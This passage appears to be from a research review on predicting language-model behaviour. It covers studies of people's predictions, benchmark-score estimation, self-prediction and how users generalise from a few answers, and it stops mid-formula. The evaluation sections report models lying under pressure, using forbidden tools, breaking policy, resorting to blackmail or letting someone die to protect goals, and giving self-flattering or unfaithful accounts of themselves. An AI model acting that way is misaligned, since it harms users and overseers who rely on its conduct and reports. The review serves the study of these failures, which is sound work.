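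Accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another, so the abstract's description of the improvement as consistent is too strong. The overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Even the 6-point gain for added context has a standard error of nearly 6 points. These figures are rough because each person made many predictions and took part in both phases. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points would take roughly 9,000 independent predictions in each phase.

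The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. It also can't show exactly how overconfident participants became, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability and participants may have been underconfident at the start. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, which the experiment can't rule out because no comparison group saw it twice without an explanation. But if participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy in one phase, it probably didn't in the other.

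Participants' written reasoning suggests that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the changed question, but not when the change concerned a condition they had ignored. Sometimes reading an explanation led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

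Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation than people did. Averaged over question types, a weaker model's prediction accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, though some of this may reflect a greater willingness to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from AI predictors, including the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, are therefore a poor guide to what people would gain.

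Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone who believed its explanation would have confidently predicted that it would let the car continue.

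Some explanations do improve people's predictions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares two ways of telling people what would have changed a system's decision. For a rejected loan application, the explanation might give a single income that would have led to approval, or a range of incomes. Only ranges significantly improved people's measured understanding compared with a control group. An evaluator can't tell from how helpful an explanation feels whether it improves their predictions.

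### Ratings of predictability

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about people's overall sense that they can predict a system. People rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", on a scale from 1 to 7.

To compare these ratings with actual predictions, Schuff and colleagues recruited 200 people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw 20 short restaurant reviews and whether a simple program had classified each one as positive or negative. The program adds up scores for individual words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive, and half of the 20 classifications were wrong. Participants then predicted its decisions on new reviews and filled in the questionnaire.

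The 200 participants felt fairly sure of themselves, with an average rating of 5.39 out of 7. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a sample of this size, that result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.09 and 0.19. A participant's rating therefore gave almost no information about how well they had predicted the program.

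Schuff and colleagues did find a link in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust, time taken and several other factors. In that model, higher predictability ratings went with moderately higher accuracy, while higher trust went with lower accuracy. People who found the program predictable also tended to trust it, so the two effects probably cancelled each other out in the raw figures. The adjusted result is interesting to researchers who have measured all these factors, but someone reading an evaluator's report usually has only a statement of confidence.

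Changes to the program and its display also affected ratings and accuracy differently. When the researchers made the program's word scores partly random, people's predictions got worse but their ratings did not fall significantly. When the program highlighted important words in colour instead of showing the same information in bar charts, ratings went up and accuracy did not change. Each version had only about 25 participants, so the study could have missed small effects.

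Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants mistook their own sense of whether a review was positive for knowledge of the program. In an earlier study, they asked 200 other people about a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two arbitrary classes. Those people had no prior opinions about which class a shape belonged to, and their ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. People who evaluate language models usually resemble the restaurant-review group, because they often know, or think they know, what a good answer would be.

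Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this kind of prior knowledge by using meaningless line charts. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify each chart, using highlighting that was supposed to mark the part the AI had used. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting was in the right place. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlighting. This result was exploratory, with about 50 people per group, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people's sense of understanding is informative when their information about the system is accurate, but someone reading a language model's account of itself generally can't verify that the account is accurate.

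The type of explanation people see can reverse the relationship between their confidence and their accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify an AI agent's goal. More confident answers were more often right with one type of explanation and less often right with another. With a third, confidence was not clearly related to accuracy.

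### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 US adults from an online research platform to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, participants predicted its character on eight scales, such as one from sycophantic to honest.

The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the instructions. For empathy, they had the model write empathetic and unempathetic replies and took the average difference in internal activity between them. The score measures how far a participant's instructions moved the activity in the direction of that difference.

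Each scale has two ends, which makes 16 traits. Toxicity never registered in the scores, and participants misjudged 11 of the other 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, but not every result fits. Participants' largest error was underestimating seriousness, a neutral trait. They also slightly underestimated how respectful the chatbots would be, and sycophancy was the only undesirable trait they significantly underestimated.

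The scores are also a doubtful standard for judging people's predictions, because they don't describe anything a chatbot did. Karny and colleagues set the top of each scale using the most extreme instructions another language model wrote for them, so a participant's rating of 8 out of 10 and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same amount of empathy. They acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made participants' predictions look more extreme than they were.

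There is stronger evidence that people could tell which instructions would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. These participants resemble the evaluator in the earlier Brier score examples who ranks items well but misjudges the overall pass rate.

About half of the participants then saw a chart of their chatbot's scores. Karny and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the traits again afterwards, so it is unknown whether the chart corrected their errors. The chart made no significant difference to how often people revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how confident they felt about predicting unintended behaviour. At least one participant noticed from the chart that honesty scored low despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

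People still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. They also reported more trust in their chatbots than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13). The evidence for an effect on trust is weak, because this difference was barely statistically significant and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the experiment.

### Good predictions from a wrong mental model

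Prediction tests avoid many of the problems with self-ratings, but people can pass them with a mistaken idea of how a system works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 1,250 US crowdworkers one of 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Some were simple, such as putting the posts with the most likes first. Others used AI models to rate posts for qualities such as good writing. Participants saw a ranked feed with no description of the algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They also described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two of the researchers graded each description from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match).

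People whose description completely matched the right rule were right 97.5% of the time, and those with a strong match 90% of the time. People with no match averaged 55%, barely better than guessing. Those who found the right rule seldom had trouble applying it.

But few people worked out the rule. Only 133 participants (11%) had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that Popowski and colleagues had classed as easy to predict. These algorithms ranked posts by a single familiar quality, such as how recent or how toxic they were, and their ratings of it were close to a person's. About 50 people had each algorithm, so roughly half of the people with these five worked out the rule. (The paper puts the share at 61%, which doesn't fit these numbers.) Of the roughly 1,000 people with the other 20 algorithms, only eight worked it out.

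People predicted a language model's ratings of writing quality with about 80% accuracy or better. They did much worse when the algorithm simply counted words like "I" and "me", because they rarely thought to look for those, so technical complexity was not the main obstacle to prediction.

About 8% of all participants, roughly 100 people, predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly even though their description matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Even if all 133 people with good descriptions also scored that high, about two in five high scorers would still have had a mostly or entirely wrong idea of the algorithm.

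They succeeded because different features of the posts happened to be correlated. One woman put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a formula of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by ranking posts from certain dates lower. Many people with the likes algorithm thought that replies or views mattered, but this didn't lower their scores, because ranking by either would have put every pair of test posts in the same order as ranking by likes.

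A good prediction score therefore shows that someone has a rule that works on cases like those in the test. The same could easily happen with a language model. Suppose a model fails at problems with many steps, and the longest questions in a benchmark usually have the most steps. An evaluator who believes the model can't handle long questions would predict its benchmark results well, but would be wrong about a short puzzle with six steps or a long question with one. To reveal this mistake, the test needs items for which the rival explanations lead to different predictions. This is a good reason to follow Chan's suggestion that the new tests in a prediction evaluation should differ from the initial ones.

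Asking evaluators to explain their predictions can help too, but a poor explanation doesn't prove that a correct prediction was luck. Baer and colleagues also found participants who predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Some may have relied on a coincidence, while others may have learned to recognise something they couldn't put into words.

In Popowski and colleagues' study, many participants with the wrong idea about how the algorithm worked wrote that they weren't sure, and their low average accuracy suggests their doubt was justified. Others listed several features without explaining how the algorithm combined them, which made their theories hard to disprove. The researchers think this sometimes led to undue confidence, though they base that on participants' written comments rather than a numerical measure.

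### Professional evaluators

Most of this evidence comes from lay users. Popowski, Schuff, Karny and their colleagues recruited people online without requiring AI expertise, and the explanation study relied on volunteers. Professional evaluators know more about language models and usually spend much longer with the one they are testing, so they may be better judges of their own understanding.

The evidence about professionals is less direct. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three certified psychiatrists rated AI-generated answers about mental health. They disagreed even after practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, apparently because they had different ideas of good clinical practice. They weren't asked to predict the answers, so this shows only that experts can disagree about answers they have already seen. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage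 In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that researchers often failed to predict the results of AI experiments, including ones they were running themselves.

### Confidence without recorded predictions

Suppose two auditors test the same model without recording any predictions, and one reports much more confidence in their understanding than the other. If confidence and accuracy were as weakly related as in Schuff and colleagues' study, the more confident auditor would be the better predictor about 52% of the time. Even with the highest correlation compatible with their data, the figure would be about 56%. (Both calculations assume that confidence and accuracy follow roughly bell-shaped distributions.)

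The link between feeling that you understand a model and predicting it well may well be stronger for auditors than for crowdworkers who have spent a few minutes with a simple program. But a regulator reading the two reports can't check this without recorded predictions. The more confident auditor might just have used software with clearer graphics, or read more of the model's explanations of itself.

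Auditors can largely solve this problem by recording predictions before they run their last batch of tests. If the tests are already over, they can at least make claims specific enough for somebody else to test later. For example, they could say that the model will refuse requests for a certain kind of help, even in another language, rather than that they understand the model well, which is too vague to test.

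## How well do existing results predict behaviour that has not been tested?

Evaluators can use a statistical method or a second language model to predict a model's untested behaviour from existing results. Several research teams have tested such predictions. Because no human evaluator makes the predictions, these experiments show how much information test results contain about untested behaviour, but not how much of it a person would notice.

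Existing results predict a model's total score on a new benchmark far better than they predict its behaviour. For example, a school choosing a chatbot could predict its total score on an untried history benchmark more reliably than whether it will answer a particular pupil's question correctly, or how often it will drop a correct answer when a pupil objects.

### The total score on another benchmark

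The best evidence in favour of scores comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Two researchers at Microsoft collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Only 23% of the cells in their table contain a score, because no company reports every benchmark. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest in four steps:

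1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together. On the new scale, the step from 90% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 90%.
2. It rescales the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
3. It fits a formula to the known scores and uses it to fill the empty cells.
4. It converts the estimates back to ordinary scores.

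The formula for a model's rescaled score on a benchmark is

estimate = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

The model's offset reflects its general strength. The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe its particular strengths, and b₁ and b₂ describe how much those strengths affect scores on the benchmark. If a model is better at coding than its general level suggests, the fit can assign a high a₁ to the model and a high b₁ to coding benchmarks. This raises the model's estimates on those benchmarks and has little effect on its other estimates.

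To test BenchPress, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from the other models' results. The median error was 4.6 points, or 7.8% of the true score. Predicting the benchmark's average score for every model would give a median error of about 10 points. No method could have eliminated the error, because the published scores come from different prompts and software, which can change a score by more than 5 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress typically ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

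A harder test treated each of 27 models as newly released. The researchers gave BenchPress only the scores of older models and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are known, the median of all 30 errors is about the fifth or sixth smallest of the 20 real ones, so only about a quarter of the real predictions would be that accurate.

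BenchPress works with so few numbers per model because benchmark scores rise and fall together. In the largest gap-free parts of the table, two factors accounted for over 90% of the differences between models, although these parts are small (the one with 13 benchmarks covers only six models). The main factor is general capability. The other separates benchmarks on coding and long documents from those on web search and competition mathematics.

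The method's typical error varies about 40-fold between models. It does worse on weaker models, models unlike any other in the table, and benchmarks that few models have taken. The researchers trained another predictor to estimate the size of each error before anyone runs the benchmark. The fifth of predicted scores with the smallest estimated errors had a median error of 1.8 points. Evaluators can use these error estimates to decide which benchmarks they still need to run.

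Language models can also predict benchmark scores. In *Look Before You Leap* (2025), Park and colleagues at Microsoft had them do so from written descriptions, without running anything. They gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models as examples. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Benchmark A". The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned what the benchmarks test and how good the models are supposed to be. It may also have memorised some of the published scores, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

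The Microsoft researchers claim only that evaluators can estimate many scores without running the test. Running it can still show whether the model has seen the questions before. It can also show where the model fails, which evaluators could not learn from the total score even if they predicted it perfectly.

### Why one score predicts another

A model's score on one mathematics benchmark might predict its score on another because both measure mathematical ability. It might also predict its score on a French benchmark, because larger models tend to do better across subjects. An evaluator who can predict both scores may have learned only that the model is large.

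*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to separate the two explanations. Social scientists explain people's test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Kearns found that, when applied to language models, this approach yields a main "ability" that largely reflects the model's size. Computer scientists condense benchmark scores into a few capability numbers and use these to predict performance on other tasks. Their method ignores measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as real differences in capability.

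Kearns combines the two approaches in his "structured capabilities model", in which an AI system's size affects a set of abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. He fitted all three approaches to results from a public leaderboard of open models. His model described the data more simply than the social scientists' approach and did not produce that approach's dominant factor, which stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' approach.

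The thesis gives evaluators a reason to care why a prediction works. Someone who knows only that large models do well will probably be wrong about a small model with unusually good training. An estimate of specific abilities is more likely to stay accurate, and it also suggests which other tasks the model should do well. But Kearns's approach requires knowing each model's size, which many companies keep secret. Only 25 of the 84 models in the BenchPress table have a published size.

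### The result on one item

To predict whether a chatbot will answer a particular question correctly, an evaluator has to find features that distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets up a competition to encourage work on predicting model behaviour. Each entry pairs a language model with an "assessor", a separate program that estimates the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. Researchers can train the assessor on the model's item-by-item results to learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. The assessor may use the question and the model's internal activity as it processes the question, but not the model's answer. This rule avoids wasting computing power on questions that the model will predictably fail, and it prevents convincing wrong answers from misleading the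 assessor.

The published data include results for 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Assessors learn from the results on some of these questions and predict the results on others. Another 5,761 questions, from BIG-Bench Hard, test whether the patterns they have learned apply to a different benchmark.

A model that always fails is the easiest to predict, so grading only the assessors' predictions would favour a useless model. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore measure how much a model can still be used for when its assessor screens the questions. They reject the questions with the lowest predicted chance of success until the model's error rate on the rest falls below a chosen limit. They call the share of questions that remain the *predictably valid region*.

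The two models from the earlier example, which both score 80 out of 100, differ greatly on this measure. Suppose a user can tolerate 5% errors. For the model that fails only organic chemistry, an assessor that recognises organic chemistry questions would reject those 20 and accept the other 80, so the predictably valid region is 80%. For the model whose failures have no pattern, every group of questions has an expected error rate of 20%, so the region is empty unless the assessor finds a group within the 5% limit by chance.

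A less accurate model can be the safer choice if its failures are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is right 66% of the time, whose assessor has a Brier score of 0.132, and one that is right 50% of the time, whose assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. Always predicting each system's overall success rate would give Brier scores of about 0.224 and 0.25, so the assessors lower the score by about 41% for the more accurate system and 88% for the less accurate one. If a person can take over whenever the assessor predicts a failure, the less accurate system may cause fewer accidents.

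Those numbers are only an illustration, and earlier attempts to predict real models' results had mixed success. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which assessors predicted results on more than 100 tasks more accurately than the models' own confidence did. But they also cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models learned to estimate their chance of answering correctly but struggled to do so on new kinds of task. Another study they cite found that models can succeed at difficult questions and fail easy ones in the same subject, so an evaluator can't safely assume that a model which passes a hard exam will also pass an easier one.

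Researchers can rate questions by the abilities they demand instead of learning each model's failures from scratch. An evaluator might then be able to say that a model usually fails when a question requires more than a certain number of steps. Such a rule is short and covers new questions, which is what Holtzman and colleagues wanted from a description of behaviour. Scales++, a method that Bean and colleagues published in 2025, uses ratings on cognitive scales to choose a small set of test questions. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, it cuts the cost of testing 18-fold with an average error of 2.9%, and it doesn't need results from other models first. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about the questions. But the error is for estimates of a model's overall performance, and individual answers are harder to predict.

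### How often a model will behave in a certain way

Safety evaluators usually want to predict how often a model will do something, such as lie under pressure, and in which situations it is most likely to. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared fifteen ways of making such predictions. They tested nine language models from six companies. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

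They used nine evaluations. One measured knowledge, as a comparison. The others measured how often a model

- gave up a correct answer when the user objected;
- chose an answer it believed was wrong because it earned more points;
- lied when its instructions pushed it to;
- treated people differently by age, sex or race;
- used a forbidden tool under pressure;
- broke an airline's booking policy for an insistent customer;
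- passed that customer to a human agent; or
- resorted to blackmail, leaked secrets or let someone die to protect its goals.

Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the evaluation of how often a model gives up correct answers, for example, each situation is a school or university subject. The model answers 20 questions in each subject, and the user then insists on a different option. The measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. A prediction method has to estimate this rate for each of 23 subjects that were not used to choose its settings.

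Blandfort and Pawar scored each method by the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across situations. A method can score well even if all its estimates are too high or too low, as long as they are higher where the behaviour is more common. The researchers left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the measured rates were either constant or too noisy for any method to predict. The table shows the average correlations for eight of the methods.

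| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, asked how often it would do this in a described situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different language model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
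| New tests of the model in similar, freshly written scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models in the same situation | 0.53 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer, it answered 0% for every subject. In the evaluation with the forbidden tool, every model predicted that it would never use the tool, which underestimated actual use by an average of 42 percentage points. Larger models' predictions about themselves were not detectably better, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

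On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates averaged 15 percentage points higher for AI agents in general than for themselves. Asking about agents in general also identified the risky situations at least as well as asking models about themselves. Even when models were shown the exact test items, their predictions matched their own behaviour (a correlation of 0.27) hardly better than that of other models (0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself mostly describes AI assistants in general, with a bias in its own favour.

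Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 roughly the same task as an evaluator reading a test report. They told it which other model it was assessing, showed it that model's measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for models given their own records. However, in a check with the six smaller models, seeing the record raised Claude's correlation by only 0.08. Most of its success apparently came from general knowledge about AI systems and the situations, rather than from the assessed model's test results. A better predictor might learn more from the same record.

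The average behaviour of other models was by far the best predictor, although it uses no information about the model being predicted. If most models give way more often on law questions than on mathematics questions, a new model probably will too. But a correlation of 0.53 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the predictions were wrong by an average of 18 percentage points. Some of that error comes from measurement, since a rate based on 20 questions can easily be 10 points too high or too low.

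There are good reasons to take these results seriously. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before they scored the final data. Nine were correct, one was partly correct, and they report the three that were wrong. The main weakness is that some evaluations, especially the two with the airline, use few situations.

### How much there is to know about one model

It may seem strange that the best way to predict a model was to ignore it. The explanation is that models behave alike in some respects and differently in others, and only the differences give an evaluator anything to learn about a particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how large the differences are with

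model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could reach. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, then r/c is 0.75, and the share of the predictable variation that is particular to this model is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. The other models account for the remaining 56%.

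The table compares six of the evaluations. Its last column shows the best result from the ten methods that made predictions about the model using the model itself or its record. Picking the best of ten after seeing the results makes these methods look better than they would in practice.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Correlation using the other models' average | Best correlation using the model or its record |
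| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, by subject | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Passing a customer to a human | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | 0.97 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

On knowledge questions, the models found the same subjects hard, so their patterns of strengths and weaknesses across subjects hardly differed. An evaluator who predicts one model's pattern well may therefore know nothing specific about that model. In a prediction evaluation of the kind Chan proposed, a regulator should also compare the developer's predictions with the average results of other models. Where models behave alike, this average is a stronger baseline than the model's own total score.

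By contrast, the models differed in which situations led them to break the rules for airline customers. Each model played a customer-service agent with access to a reservation database and a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer kept demanding a change that the policy did not allow, and the researchers counted how often the model made it. The other models' behaviour did not help predict when a given model would break the policy, and the model's own record and predictions did not help much. This result is especially discouraging for safety evaluators, because breaking a policy under pressure is the kind of behaviour they most need to predict.

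The figure of 0.97 is uncertain, however, because it comes from only seven situations. In the separate set of situations that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose settings, the other models' average correlated at 0.32 with a model's behaviour, which would imply a somewhat lower share. Because a different set of comparison models might have explained more, they treat the share as an upper limit and use it mainly to rank the evaluations. The low correlations in the last column may also partly reflect how hard it is to predict a long conversation, since even the methods that used the exact test items had only the start of the conversation.

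### Situations that no model has been tested in

BenchPress and the average of other models' scores can predict a model's result on a test only if other models have already taken that test. They can save a developer the expense of running the test again, but they can't predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has tried. After a model's release, users will put it in many such situations.

An evaluator could instead write new scenarios that resemble the situation and see what the model does. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write the scenarios from a short description, ran each model on them and used the results as predictions. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only 0.14. Letting GPT-5.5 see the real test items while it wrote the scenarios didn't help.

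The scenarios did work well in the evaluation of blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where their correlation of 0.56 was the highest of any method. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original items for this evaluation, the correlation fell to 0.27. It imitated their format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly every imitation of the scenario in which someone dies, although they had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of some versions of the original. The scenarios written from a short description presented the decision immediately. A test can therefore closely resemble the real situation but lack the feature that leads the model to misbehave, and an evaluator who doesn't understand why the model misbehaves can't easily tell.

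Existing results are also hard to use for prediction when a model never fails. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 didn't misbehave once in that evaluation, which had 24 situations with 20 runs in each. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave them out because there were no differences between situations to predict. The 480 runs without a failure suggest an average failure rate below about 0.6% across the tested situations, but 20 clean runs in any single situation are still compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. The models may also have recognised the test, which is public and well known, and Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule this out.

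Blandfort and Pawar suggest that evaluators who can't measure a behaviour directly use measurements from a similar model, or ask the model about AI agents in general. They advise against relying on what the model says about itself. Measurements from a similar model are a sensible substitute when the model-specific share is low. But estimating that share requires test results from the model itself, so an evaluator who has none can't know how good the substitute is.

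## What do people infer about a model from a few of its answers?

Someone trying out a new chatbot usually sees it answer only a few questions before forming an opinion about what else it can do. If it solves a physics problem, they may trust it with algebra too, but have no new opinion about its Japanese. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from observed answers to expected ones the *human generalization function*. People's expectations determine which questions they give a model, and therefore how often it is wrong in practice.

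### When users choose the questions

Write f(x) for a model's answer to question x, and let t be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On a fixed test, where question x has a weight of p(x),

performance on a fixed test = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)),

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. In a benchmark with 100 equally weighted items, every p(x) is 1/100, and the formula gives the ordinary average score.

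After a model's release, its users decide what to ask it. If h(x | f) is the share of question x among everything people ask model f, then

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

The mix of questions now depends on the model. A model that impresses people will get questions they would never have given a weaker one, and it may fail many of them.

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A's users quickly see that it can only do arithmetic. B's users see it do arithmetic and advanced calculus, and conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

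| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on 100 arithmetic questions | 100 | 100 |
| Correct on 100 single-variable calculus questions | 0 | 0 |
| Correct on 100 multivariable calculus questions | 0 | 100 |
| Score on all 300 | 33% | 67% |
| Questions that users give it | 100 | 300 |
| Share of those it answers correctly | 100% | 67% |

Model B answers every question that model A can answer and 100 more, so it scores at least as well as A on any fixed test, however the questions are weighted. But A ranks above B when people use the models.

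Whether A is the better product depends on how much harm mistakes do. B gives its users 200 correct answers, twice as many as A, but also 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, A's net benefit to its users is 100 and B's is 200 − 100c. B is therefore worse whenever c is greater than 1, as it presumably is for an engineer calculating a load. If B's users knew about the gap, they would ask it 200 questions and get 200 correct answers. The harm comes from what they believe about B, and B's benchmark score would be 67% whether or not they knew about the gap.

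Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one passes every question the other passes, as long as the stronger model fails at least one question and the weaker one passes at least one. In the proof, users give the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it passes. Real users are unlikely to choose questions this way, so the proof shows only that a reversal can happen, and how often it does depends on how people generalise.

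### Nineteen thousand judgements

To find out, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Respondents saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. In the paper's notation, b(x | f) is the estimate for question x beforehand and b(x | x′, f) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′. The change in belief is

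Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any model, so respondents couldn't rely on a product's reputation. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU tasks range from mathematics to law, and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks were chosen because language models found them difficult.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. This was true in both a pilot and the first full stage, which had 8,805 responses. Haste may explain some of this, since the median respondent finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, or at most 48 seconds per pair. But keeping the same estimate is also sensible when the two questions are unrelated. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, isn't much evidence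 about arithmetic.

Most random pairs would not have changed people's minds, so Vafa and colleagues looked for pairs that would. After each of seven survey stages, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT ranked highest. This produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test set, they asked at least eight people about each of 492 further pairs and recorded the majority response. Counting each majority response as one judgement, the total is 18,972.

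Beliefs changed in 43% of the test pairs. The researchers chose the pairs aiming for an even split, so this figure doesn't measure how often people change their minds in ordinary use. They took two-thirds of the pairs from the 1% that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs and one-third from the 1% it rated least likely.

### Can the changes be predicted?

People's revisions followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues measured how well several methods could predict whether a pair would change beliefs. They used AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

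| What the prediction uses | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Only whether the first answer was correct | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey, reading both questions | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 |

BERT's result probably overstates its accuracy. An earlier version of BERT chose the test pairs from the two extremes of its own predictions, so the set contains few of the borderline cases that are hardest to predict. GPT-4 also had only ten examples to learn from, while BERT had thousands. The results are good evidence that people generalise in a consistent way that depends on the questions' subject, but much weaker evidence that small models predict people's generalisations better than large ones do.

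When Vafa and colleagues applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted an average probability of 46% that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because about half of the judgements used to train BERT came from the later stages, which favoured pairs likely to change people's minds. But survey respondents also revised their estimates more often after wrong answers. One of BERT's predictions suggests a reason. Seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would hardly affect people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong would make them doubt that it could do the chemistry. One respondent explained a revised estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

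### Larger models and costly mistakes

These beliefs are useful only if they match what models can do. To check, Vafa and colleagues gave questions from the two benchmarks to eight language models and compared the results with people's expected beliefs, as estimated by BERT. If y is 1 when the model is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and b is the estimated belief that it will be correct, each question scores

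y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b).

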